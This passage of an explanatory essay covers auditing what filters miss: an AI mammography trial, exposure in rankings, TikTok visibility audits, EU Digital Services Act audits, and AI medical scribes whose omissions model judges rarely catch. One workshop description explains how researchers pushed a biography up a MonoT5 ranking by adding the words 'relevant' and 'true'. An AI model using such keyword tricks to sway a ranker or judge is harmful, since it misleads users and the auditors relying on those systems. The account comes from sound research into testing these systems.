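The sensitivity figures also leave out cancers that nobody had yet diagnosed. Random assignment should have put roughly equal numbers of cancers in the two groups, but doctors found about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. If the second group also had 420, two radiologists without AI found only 62% of them at screening. Chance may account for some of the gap, and some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Such overdiagnosis is a particular concern for in situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue. Screening with AI found 68 of these, compared with 45 without it.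 About half of the increase was in high-grade cases and none was in the lowest grade, which is somewhat reassuring.

### What the trial means for skipping human readers

The trial supports replacing the second radiologist for most scans, at least with experienced readers and this procedure. It didn't test letting software clear scans alone. In the early results, 30,464 women had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found cancer in six of them. A clinic might conclude that radiologists could skip reading three-quarters of the scans and miss only six of the 244 cancers found at screening.

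That calculation counts only the cancers that a radiologist spotted despite seeing a low score. In earlier studies of the same software version, 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10, so more than half had lower scores. The clinic would need to know how many of those a radiologist could have seen.

Interval cancers are better evidence than false alarms of whether low scores made radiologists overlook cancers. The interval cancer results are encouraging, although the trial can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks on suspicious areas. Lång and colleagues take the unchanged rate of false alarms as a sign that showing the scores didn't cause harmful automation bias, but that rate doesn't count overlooked cancers. They also warn that radiologists might rely on the software more as they get used to it.

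The researchers tested one AI system with one make of mammography machine, and radiologists at a single centre read all the scans. The results on interval cancers came out in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined the study. A hospital that changes its software every year would be using a different version by the time it had comparable results.

### The cost and ethics of random checks

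Giving random low-scoring scans a second reading would produce results sooner but take a lot of work. Suppose second readers could find one more cancer in every 10,000 scans with scores of 1 to 7. Finding ten of these cancers would take 100,000 readings, or 2,000 hours at the rate of 50 an hour that Lång and colleagues assume.

The Swedish ethics authority waived written consent for MASAI. The screening invitations told women about the trial and let them opt out, and only 127 of the first 80,160 did. The researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women had joined. AI-supported screening had by then found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, and the researchers could have stopped the trial if it had found only three.

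Whether it is fair to check people at random depends on what the check involves. An unexpected interview benefits a job applicant, and the employer pays for it. A random biopsy could injure a healthy person, and an unannounced visit from a child-protection investigator could frighten a family that has done nothing wrong. Randomly releasing defendants whom a judge considers dangerous would put other people at risk.

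Avoiding random checks altogether also harms people, because a filter's mistakes continue unmeasured. An agency can often begin with a less intrusive check. A child-protection team, for example, could discuss a few randomly chosen reports that a hotline supervisor had closed, and send an investigator only if the discussion raised a concern, rather than visiting randomly chosen families.

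## Auditing the order of search results and feeds

A law firm can check what its software missed by looking through the documents it set aside, but a researcher studying TikTok or Google from outside has no access to what was left out. Only the company knows how many videos or pages it could have shown, so an outsider lacks the total needed to calculate recall. The list also changes from user to user and often from hour to hour. There is no agreed standard of relevance either, since two people who type the same query may want different things, and it is even harder to say what someone wants from a feed.

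Outside auditors mostly make comparisons. They might check whether two accounts get different results, or whether posts on one side of an argument reach fewer people. These comparisons can reveal unequal treatment, but they can't show how much worthwhile material never reached anyone.

### How a small difference in score becomes a large difference in attention

Exposure is the amount of attention an item receives because of its place in a ranking. Because of position bias, it falls quickly down the list even when the items are almost equally good. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) uses a common formula for exposure, 1 ÷ log(1 + position), which gives the top place an exposure of 1 when the logarithm is base 2. The paper gives the example of a website that shows employers six software engineers, where a relevance of 0.77 means that 77% of employers would consider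 that applicant relevant.

| Position | Applicant | Relevance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The women's average relevance is about 4% lower than the men's, but their average exposure is 45% lower (0.39 compared with 0.71). Singh and Joachims report an exposure gap of 30%, which doesn't match their formula.

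The website could show the men first to half of the employers and the women first to the other half. Both groups would then have an average exposure of 0.55. Singh and Joachims measure a ranking's usefulness by multiplying each applicant's relevance by their exposure and adding up the results. Alternating would reduce this usefulness by about 0.6%. Their method finds the most useful mix of rankings that satisfies a chosen fairness rule. They doubt that one rule would suit every kind of ranking.

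The formula is only an assumption about how people read. If an employer stops after three applicants, the women get no exposure at all.

### Ranked low or never considered

Many search engines and feeds work in stages. A fast first stage picks a candidate set of a few hundred or a few thousand items from the whole collection, and a slower, more accurate model puts them in order. An item outside the candidate set can't appear in the results, however highly the second model would have ranked it.

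*All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes a Wikipedia search system that ranks articles in two stages. BM25, an older method, scores articles by the words they share with the query. MonoT5, a neural model that compares meanings, then reorders BM25's top 100. If someone searches for "famous doctor" and BM25 ranks the biography of a "renowned surgeon" 140th, MonoT5 never scores that biography, though it might have ranked it highly.

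Improving MonoT5 wouldn't help, because it can only reorder the same 100 articles. If those include 30 of the 50 relevant articles in the collection, recall can't exceed 60%, whatever their order. Rezk and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jaenich and colleagues, which found that an article's exposure depends more on whether it gets into the candidate set than on its position there. The study also found that reordering for fairness is unlikely to fully correct a biased first stage.

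An outside auditor can sometimes tell whether a search system ranked an article low or left it out. If the article appears 80th, it was ranked low. If it doesn't appear at all, the auditor can search for its exact title. If that search finds it, the article is in the collection but was left out for the original query, probably at the first stage. A feed is harder to test because users can't search it for a particular post.

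People often use the term "shadow ban" when a platform makes someone's posts less visible without telling them. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) reports a more precise classification by Risius and Blasiak. In a ghost ban, only the author can see the post. A search ban removes it from search results, and a search suggestion ban removes it from the suggestions that appear as people type. "Downtiering" means that the algorithm shows the post to fewer people. An auditor with a second account can often detect a ghost ban or a search ban, because the post is missing where it should appear. Downtiering is much harder to prove, since the auditor has to estimate how many people would otherwise have seen the post.

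### Methods for outside auditors

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) describes six ways to audit a platform. They differ in how well they detect demotion (ranking an item lower) and omission.

| Method | Demotion | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit: read the ranking code | Can reveal a rule that lowers certain items, but not its full effect | Can reveal a rule that excludes items, but not which ones it excludes |
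| User survey: ask people what they have experienced | Collects suspicions worth testing | People can't report posts they never knew about |
| Scraping: use a program to copy what the site displays | Records each item's position | Can show that a known item is missing |
| Programmatic access: request data through an interface for software | Can track views over time | Limited to data the company provides |
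| Test accounts: have programs imitate users | Can compare the order that different users get | Can find items that only some accounts receive |
| Data from users: have volunteers record what they see | Shows the order real people get | Misses items that no volunteer receives |

Code audits usually require the company's cooperation or a regulator's legal powers. Even with access, the code of a system that learns from data may show only its goal, such as keeping people watching, and not the order in which it will place items. The institute adds that few engineers at a large company understand how all the parts work together.

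Surveys have a different weakness, which is that respondents can be wrong about whether a platform shadow-banned them. In a 2022 American survey, people who believed they had been shadow-banned most often concluded this from a drop in likes, views or other engagement, but engagement can also fall because a post is dull or was posted while its audience was asleep.

### A test for hidden demotion on TikTok

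In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) tested whether TikTok was showing one side's posts to fewer people. They chose 67 accounts that took sides on American immigration enforcement, Donald Trump or Israel and Palestine. Every hour for 26 days in April 2026, a program recorded the public counts of views, likes, comments, shares and saves on 2,753 of the accounts' videos, producing 556,946 observations. Three language models voted on which videos were about the chosen topics. The researchers measured reach as views per 1,000 followers.

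A comparison of all the hourly observations showed a gap in reach between pro-Israel and pro-Palestine accounts (p < 10⁻¹⁴⁰). A comparison using one figure for each of the 25 accounts showed no sign of a gap (p = 0.81). The results for 31 pro-Trump and anti-Trump accounts changed in the same way. Too few accounts posted about immigration enforcement to draw a conclusion.

The tiny p-value came from counting the same videos again every hour. A video with 50,000 views at noon will usually have about 50,000 at one o'clock, so the second count adds almost no information. Ibrahim and Girmay calculate that 173,050 hourly observations contained about as much information as 960 separate videos. They also shuffled the political labels among the accounts at random, so any remaining gap was due to chance. The hourly comparison produced a significant gap 95% of the time, while the account comparison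 produced one 4% of the time, close to the expected 5%.

The pro-Palestine and pro-Israel accounts also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The typical pro-Palestine account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israel one. Views on TikTok don't rise in proportion to followers, so dividing views by followers makes large accounts look suppressed. Pro-Palestine accounts also posted mostly in Arabic, and the program began recording their videos much sooner after posting than pro-Israel accounts' videos.

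Ibrahim and Girmay conclude that there is no evidence of moderate or large suppression. This is a fair description of their data, but TikTok could still have been giving one side a substantial advantage. They estimate that a randomly chosen pro-Trump account would have greater reach than a randomly chosen anti-Trump account 54% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 75%. The interval for Israel and Palestine is similar.

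Anti-Trump and pro-Palestine accounts got more likes, shares and saves per view. The researchers think this reflects more engaged audiences, though they accept that TikTok could in principle demote posts that provoke strong reactions. View counts depend on both how TikTok ranks posts and how people behave, and the two effects could be separated only with the company's own records.

### Test accounts and real users' feeds

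Test accounts give auditors more control. An auditor can create two that differ only in their listed age or viewing history, then compare their feeds. But the programs that run these accounts don't behave quite like people, and platforms try to remove the accounts. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits of this kind and found that the results were hard to reproduce and soon out of date. TikTok banned five of the researchers' accounts towards the end of the audit and another 15 afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers couldn't run the audit there.

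The researchers think part of the problem was their proxy servers, some of which were not in the country the provider claimed. An auditor should also check the accounts afterwards, because a platform may restrict an account without banning it, and its feed may then be unlike anyone else's.

Auditors need these accounts mainly because platforms tailor feeds to each user. For a general feed, an auditor can just request the list repeatedly, as *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) did for 11 months with r/popular, Reddit's feed of popular posts.

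To find out whether a different order would affect people, researchers have to change what real users see, which they have sometimes done with a company's help. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. This substantially changed what the users saw but had little effect on their political attitudes.

In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published an experiment on X that didn't need the company's help. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 people used a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension showed some people more of these posts and others fewer. This changed how warmly people felt towards the other party by a little over two points on a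 100-point scale.

Because the researchers assigned people at random, this is good evidence that the order caused the change. The method can also test a new ranking before any platform adopts it. But it can't show which posts X left out before sending the feed to the browser, so it is much better for studying demotion than omission.

### What 21 people noticed in a manipulated ranking

Rezk and colleagues at the universities of Glasgow and Strathclyde used their Wikipedia search system to study what ordinary users notice when asked to do an audit. They ran three workshops in November and December 2025 with 21 people, whom they recruited on campus and paid £40 each. Most were students or researchers, but the group also included a retired teacher and an analytics manager. Each two-and-a-half-hour workshop began with a short introduction to auditing, using TikTok as an example.

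The participants first searched for "famous doctor" using BM25 alone. The results scored 0.09 out of 1 on a standard measure of how close relevant results are to the top, and participants mostly blamed the limits of keyword matching. They then repeated the search with MonoT5, which scored a perfect 1 and returned mostly biographies. Several people noticed that these were largely of European men, which the score didn't measure, but they still thought the ranker was working properly.

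For the third task, the researchers let participants switch between the rankers, see where articles came from and filter them. An "auto-fairness" button evened out the mix of results. Participants found these controls useful for spotting bias, but one compared filtering to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". Participants also wanted to know what was in the collection and to be able to report bad results. Another participant pointed out that "you have to know what 100 looks like" to judge whether 20 is a lot. Outside auditors have the same problem when they try to measure recall.

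In the last task, participants searched for "Tylenol", an American painkiller, and saw MonoT5's top five results. One was a biography of Helen Keaney that normally ranked 17th. The researchers had pushed it into the top five by adding the words "Tylenol", "relevant" and "true" to its title and the extract shown below it. The last two words exploit a weakness in how MonoT5 judges relevance.

Most participants accepted the results as genuine, even though they were there to audit the system. They began to question the biography only after the organisers asked them several times to look more closely. One then noticed that the extract mentioned Tylenol twice in the same list of brands. After learning about the manipulation, participants said they had expected the AI to be more sophisticated.

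Rezk and colleagues think that MonoT5's earlier success made people less suspicious. This is plausible, and it resembles the automation bias found in other experiments. But every group saw the tasks in the same order, so everyone had seen MonoT5 do well before they looked for a manipulated result. People may also have missed it because they were tired, or because they expected an odd result or two in any search. Tylenol isn't a British brand, so some may not have known what to expect. Keaney had apparently advertised it, which would make her biography a less obvious mistake. The paper doesn't report how many people noticed the manipulation without help.

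The workshops are better evidence of what users can contribute. Participants noticed a skew towards European men that a perfect relevance score did not reveal. They also asked about the collection, which an audit of the ranking alone would not cover.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Companies don't have to help most outside auditors, but the EU's Digital Services Act gives some of them legal backing. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that about 45 million people, or 10% of the EU's population, use each month. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that these services must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and fundamental rights that come from their algorithms. They must also offer recommendations that aren't based on profiling the user. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

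Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year, and the company chooses and pays the auditor. Under Article 40, researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks, and others who meet certain conditions can get access to public data. Internal data could be more useful for finding omissions, because it may include the items a ranker considered but didn't show.

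Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform must normally tell users when it removes or demotes their posts for being illegal or breaking its rules. A user who receives a notice of demotion doesn't need statistics to prove it. But the platform doesn't have to notify users every time it ranks a post low only because its system predicts little interest.

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Act in August 2026 because it can search the web, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional rules. An auditor of an AI answer service will need to know which pages it retrieved and which it cited, because a page could be left out at either stage.

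### What the audits have covered

The first 19 services published their audits in late 2024. All except Wikipedia failed on at least one obligation, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In the second round, 19 of 21 services received a negative overall opinion. But KPMG (2026), which audits TikTok, counts 79% of the individual conclusions in that round as positive, up from 72%, and 6% as negative, down from 11%.

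An auditor may reach a positive conclusion without testing the ranking. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) examines the accounting firm EY's audit of YouTube. EY checked that the main factors in YouTube's recommendation code matched the ones YouTube had disclosed to the public. But EY stated that it gave no assurance about "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their audits.

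Holznagel also criticises auditors for accepting companies' own interpretations of the law and doing little testing. For example, campaigners had complained that profiling on Facebook didn't stay off after users turned it off. EY's audit didn't mention this problem, though an auditor could have found it by using the app. The audit regulations require tests of algorithms only when the auditor has "reasonable doubts", but Holznagel thinks published research had already given auditors plenty of reasons to doubt.

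Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined all 19 reports from the first round and likewise found significant problems in how auditors checked companies' transparency practices. The reports are also getting harder to compare from year to year. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, note that several companies have changed how they score risks, and that Meta has merged its Facebook and Instagram assessments, cutting their length by 45%. They have built a tool for searching the reports, but it matches exact words, so it has the same weakness as the searches in Blair and Maron's study.

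The European Commission has preliminarily found violations in 20 cases and fined three companies, as inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports. It fined AliExpress €550 million, Temu €200 million and X €120 million. The decision against X is the most relevant to audits, because X's violations included failing to give researchers proper access to public data. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Temu was fined for an inadequate risk assessment. None of the three fines was for demoting or omitting lawful posts.

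Meta avoided a decision on its complaints system by making commitments that became binding in November 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that Facebook and Instagram users will be able to explain why they disagree when a post is removed or demoted, and attach evidence. The European Commission is still investigating how visible Meta makes political content.

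### Whether companies choose lenient auditors

Companies choose their own auditors, which gives them an incentive to avoid strict ones. The main example is X, whose first auditor was FTI Consulting. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on a company's risk duties. Among other things, FTI found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommendation system affected systemic risks. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but limiting their reach, and FTI criticised it for treating this only as a way to reduce risk, without considering the risks the policy might create.

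X rejected FTI's recommendations on these duties, saying that the Commission was still investigating and might interpret the law differently. X then replaced FTI with BDO, which belongs to an industry group with EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group advises auditors in many cases not to reach conclusions on duties the Commission is already investigating, and BDO followed that advice. Albert asks whether companies have already captured the audit system.

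Auditors reply that they can't reach a sound conclusion when the Commission may have important evidence they haven't seen. Deloitte gave this reason in 2026 for excluding seven potential risks from its audit of the online shop Shein. Some of those risks concerned how Shein explains its recommendations and lets users change them. BDO's report on X includes documents attesting that BDO meets the Act's independence requirements. Changing auditors isn't suspicious in itself, since some other EU rules require companies to do it periodically.

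AliExpress is a counterexample to the charge. KPMG audited it in the first round and gave no conclusion on its main risk duties because the Commission was investigating. AliExpress also changed auditors, and by 2026 it was using FTI. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI found the company "has not demonstrated that its mitigation measures were sufficiently effective" against illegal and unsafe products. FTI has also found for two years in a row that Pornhub doesn't do enough to protect children.

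The evidence that companies deliberately choose lenient auditors comes mostly from X, and even there Albert is inferring the motive. The auditors' shared policy is a bigger problem because it affects companies that never change firms. EY skipped 14 provisions in its first audit of Facebook, including part of the duty to tell users about demotion. Holznagel argues that nothing in Article 37 allows this, and EY said that Facebook had cooperated fully. FTI had managed to reach conclusions about X while the Commission was investigating.

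If the Commission appointed the auditors and companies still paid for them, companies could no longer pick lenient ones. But auditors could still skip the duties under investigation. The Commission could require them to report their findings on those duties, while making clear that it might reach a different conclusion with evidence they hadn't seen.

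## What AI summaries leave out

A summary filters the facts inside a document, whereas search engines and feeds choose among whole pages and posts. The facts it omits stay in a source that the reader may never open. The usual measures still apply. If a transcript contains 40 facts that the reader needed and the summary includes 30 of them, its recall is 75%.

The hard part is deciding which 40 facts to count. Summaries are meant to leave things out, so an auditor who counted every missing detail would fail them all. The auditor needs a standard of materiality, which counts a missing fact only if its absence could change what the reader does.

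Most of the detailed evidence comes from medicine, where AI scribes turn a doctor's conversation with a patient into a draft note for the doctor to check and sign. *AI Scribes* (Coiera and Fraile-Navarro, 2026) warns that adoption is well ahead of robust evidence that these products are safe. An omission can do harm long after the appointment, because the next doctor to treat the patient will read the note and have no recording to compare it with.

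### Deciding which facts matter

Two careful graders can disagree about which facts are material. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had two language models grade 171 details that a scribe could plausibly get wrong as critical, supporting or peripheral. The models gave the same grade 66% of the time. That sounds reasonable, but two graders who both call most details critical will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

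kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two models scored 0.18, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement. The models exceeded that by seven of a possible 41 percentage points. The disagreement mostly went one way. Of 52 details that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical.

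The researchers then wrote a rubric with questions to answer in order. An error is critical if it would plausibly lead a competent doctor to do something different, if it removes a safety net, or if it creates a later risk, such as an unrecorded allergy. An error that only weakens the note as a record is supporting, and anything else is peripheral. A grader torn between two grades picks the lower one. With this rubric, two models reached a kappa of 0.66.

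The rubric probably accounts for only part of the rise in kappa from 0.18 to 0.66. The first test compared successive versions from one model family, while the second compared models from different families and covered 683 details. On a harder comparison closer to the original one, kappa with the rubric was between 0.50 and 0.56, which is still a large improvement.

Agreement on the grades also doesn't show that they are right. On one set of details, a model graded 51% as critical without the rubric and 64% with it. A doctor not otherwise involved in the research used the rubric to grade 12 errors from real products. Nine of the doctor's grades matched the existing ones, and the other three were one grade apart. An auditor of legal or financial summaries would need a different rubric, because different facts change what readers of those summaries do.

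### Notes with one known error

Auditors can test an AI summary by comparing it with an expert's, but the expert's summary may also leave out facts. Fox and colleagues used a model to check 98 clinicians' notes from two public collections against the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in the first collection and 7.1 in the second, and more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. The model applied a strict standard, and the notes in the first collection were brief by design. Even so, an auditor who treated such notes as complete would mark a summary down for including facts that the expert had left out.

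The researchers therefore worked from the transcripts. A model listed the facts in each one, other models checked the list, and the researchers used it to repair the clinician's note. They then copied each repaired note and planted one error in the copy. This produced 500 pairs of notes, 298 with a fact removed and 202 with something added or altered. The consultations used actors or invented scripts, not real patients.

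About a third of the facts in the notes appeared in more than one place, which made them hard to remove completely. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the failed attempts either left the fact in the note in some form or produced a note that no longer read naturally.

The researchers then tested whether a model judge could find the errors. A model judge is a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems. Companies use such judges because people can't check every note. The researchers tried eight versions, varying whether the judge looked only for unsupported statements or also for missing information, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score out of ten, and whether it answered once or eight times.

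For each pair, the researchers checked whether the judge scored the flawed note below the sound one. Ties counted as half, so random guessing would score 0.50. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

In real use, a judge sees only one note, which is harder than comparing a pair. The most sensitive version flagged 42% of the notes with omissions, but it also flagged 32% of the sound ones. The version that did best on pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the sound ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

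### Remedies that didn't work

Telling the judge to look for missing information, asking it for a score, and taking eight votes each slightly improved the paired results. None of these changes made the judge useful on a single note, because it either flagged almost nothing or flagged omissions incorrectly as well as correctly.

Composo, the researchers' employer, already used a judge whose instructions said that omissions are not errors. Deleting that statement lowered the share of omissions the judge caught from 16% to 13%. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised the share to 26% without causing more false alarms, but the judge still wrongly flagged 12% of sound notes.

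The researchers also used an optimiser, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. Its best prompts looked promising on the consultations used to choose them, but the gains disappeared on 47 consultations the optimiser had not used.

These results apply mainly to judges run with little computation, because the main tests used one family of models that gave short answers without reasoning first. When the researchers let a plain judge reason before answering, its paired score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. A judge from another family caught about 20% of the omissions with at most 3.6% false alarms. Both were still much better at spotting added or altered content than omissions, so newer models may reduce the problem without removing it.

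### AbsenceBench

Researchers had already found the same weakness outside medicine, on a much simpler task. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, lists of numbers and proposed code changes. They gave 14 language models the original and shortened versions and asked which lines were missing, a question a person could answer by comparing the two side by side.

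They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall alone wouldn't work as the score, because a model could get full marks by listing every line of the original. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on, averaged 71%. It scored 95% on lists of numbers but only 31% on code.

When the researchers added lines from *Harry Potter* to the poems instead of removing lines, the three models they tested found almost all of the additions. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they may not notice when a summary lacks one important fact.

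Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate one piece of text to another, because a missing line leaves the model nothing to attend to. Scores improved by about 36% on average when the researchers put a marker in each gap, which supports this explanation. But the marker also showed the models where to look, so the result doesn't establish why they failed. Someone checking a summary can't add the markers without already knowing what is missing. The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

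### Checking a list of facts

The method that partly worked replaces the question "Is anything missing?" with a series of smaller ones. One of the test notes lacked the patient's allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic. The method handles such a note in four steps:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the facts that matter, about 39 for a typical consultation. It doesn't see the note, so the note can't influence the list.
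2. Another step removes duplicates and facts that the transcript doesn't support, and grades the rest using the rubric. An unrecorded drug allergy is critical.
3. A model looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent. The allergy is absent.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent, and it names the fact and quotes the transcript.

The best ordinary judge disagreed with the fact-list method about this note and many others. Fox, a physician, reviewed ten of these disagreements without knowing which method had produced which verdict, and agreed with the fact-list method every time. He also designed that method, so the result needs repeating with outside doctors.

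A second version uses a single prompt that tells the model to list the facts and then check them. The optimiser had written this prompt earlier, but it didn't work until the researchers allowed the model to reason. This version costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the separate steps, but it gives only a score and doesn't name the missing fact.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Sound notes that it flagged |
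|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge on paired notes | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Fact list, separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Fact list, one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The two versions did better on critical omissions, catching 40% and 59% of them.

Most of the improvement came from making the model give a verdict on each fact. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the same kind of list but asked for one overall score, its paired result rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. With a separate verdict on each fact, the paired result was 0.79.

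Averaging the verdicts can hide a serious omission, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average, even if that fact is an allergy. Sound notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. In one test, flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 2.7 times as many omissions as flagging notes whose average fell below a minimum, with the same rate of false alarms.

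Suppose that 150 of 1,000 notes lack a material fact. At the rates in the table, the separate steps would flag 37 of those notes and 23 of the other 850. About 60% of the flags would be correct, so a doctor should take a flag seriously. But 113 of the 940 unflagged notes would also lack a material fact. The risk of an omission would fall only from 15% before the check to 12% for an unflagged note, so the absence of a flag is very little reassurance.

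Real notes also need a different threshold. The researchers tested both versions on 261 notes from commercial scribes. The single prompt flagged 85% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but it also flagged 44% of the notes in which an earlier audit had confirmed no error. Some of the flags in this second group were probably correct, because the audit used a strict standard. After the researchers reset the threshold, the prompt caught 32% of the omissions with 5% false alarms.

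### When the fact survives somewhere else

Both versions fail when a note loses the main statement of a fact but still mentions it elsewhere. In one of the study's examples, a note recorded an important examination finding twice. When the researchers removed both mentions, the fact-list method named the missing finding. No method flagged the note when they removed the finding from the examination section but left a reference to it in the doctor's conclusions.

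The main test had 57 pairs like this. The separate steps caught none of them, and the single prompt caught four, which is about as many as false alarms alone would produce.

In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full collection, the surviving mention of the fact was under a different heading. A doctor who reads the whole note will still find it, but a hurried doctor who checks only the examination section could conclude that the examination was normal. The auditor therefore has to decide whether a fact counts as present if it appears anywhere in the note, or only where a reader would look for it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they haven't tested this.

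### Three commercial note-taking products

In *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers counted errors in 565 notes that three commercial scribes produced from 142 consultations. One AI model proposed 13,678 errors, then discarded the less important ones, leaving 5,898. Two models reviewed these with instructions to reject any they could reasonably argue against, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 confirmed errors, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one.

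Some notes for telephone appointments described physical examinations that couldn't have happened. One note recorded a dose of paracetamol as half the actual amount. One product repeatedly left out the diagnosis. In one case, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included only the resulting advice and not the diagnosis.

The AI scribes had no access to patient records, which may have led them to invent names, sexes and dates. Without those errors, the share of notes with a confirmed error falls to 24.8%. The audit included no notes that doctors had written unaided, so it can't show whether the scribes made records better or worse.

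Omissions made up only 23% of the confirmed errors, but human audits have found much higher shares. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) found that omissions were 83% of one product's errors and 54% of another's. In two other audits that Fox and colleagues cite, the shares were 76% and 86%.

One reason for the gap is that the reviewing models confirmed only 6% of the candidates from the search for omissions, compared with 25% of those from the search for invented content. Checking whether a dose appears in a transcript is easy, but deciding whether a note should have mentioned something takes judgement. One of the two reviewing models later re-examined 40 of the rejected omissions, so it was partly checking its own decisions. It found that the reviewers had rejected 17 as immaterial, nine as unnecessary in that kind of note, and ten because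 the fact appeared elsewhere. Three of the rejections looked like mistakes, and in the last case the transcript had never contained the fact.

Strict review can't fully explain the gap, though. In a sample of 115 notes, omissions were 31% of the errors sent to reviewers, so even if the reviewers had accepted all of them, the share would still have been far below 54%. The rest of the gap must come from the earlier search, the first filter for importance, or differences between the products and consultations. A model did the search, and the benchmark suggests that models are poor at noticing what isn't there, so the search probably missed many omissions.

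The studies' results are closer when they count notes with omissions instead of counting errors. Fox and colleagues found at least one confirmed omission in 15% of notes, and a study in which doctors assessed their own AI-drafted notes found omissions in 18%. Both figures are probably too low, because the reviewers in the first study were strict about confirming omissions and the second study relied on doctors to notice what was missing.

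How strictly the reviewers defined a material error affected the total even more. Under the strict instructions, one of the reviewing models confirmed 9% of the proposed errors. When the researchers asked it to review the same sample by the standard of an informal check before signing, it confirmed 79%. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 28% to 97%. A buyer who hears that a product makes errors in 28% of notes therefore needs to know what the reviewers counted as an error.

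Two doctors checked some of the results without knowing which errors the models had confirmed. They judged 32 of the 33 confirmed errors to be real, but also all 13 of the rejected ones they saw. Their own standard may be closer to the lenient standard. They may also have tended to accept whatever was presented to them as an error, since they agreed with 45 of the 46 they saw.

### What doctors catch

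Doctors are supposed to catch these mistakes before signing the summary. In Great Britain, an AI scribe that only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review doesn't count as a medical device, and Fox and colleagues report that this classification depends on the clinician's review. They didn't test how many of the errors a doctor would notice during that review.

In a study of a different task, Joshua Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review the messages. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions. Unlike the model judges, they did about as badly with factual errors.

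The physicians in that study had no source document to compare the messages with. A doctor who has just seen the patient knows much more, and in other studies, mostly of easier tasks, people caught up to 92% of errors. Memory is still an unreliable check, especially after 30 appointments in a day. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a trial at a single medical group, doctors and other staff checked random samples of their own notes. They considered the scribe safe as long as someone reviewed every note before submitting it. This kind of audit probably undercounts omissions, because a person who forgot a detail wouldn't notice it was missing.

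### Summaries of public consultations

Governments have the same problem when they ask the public to comment on a proposed policy and receive thousands of replies. Officials can't keep every reply in mind, so they usually work from a list of common themes. The UK government's Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to produce that list. Consult generates themes for each question and matches every reply to them (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, *Consult Evaluation*, 2025).

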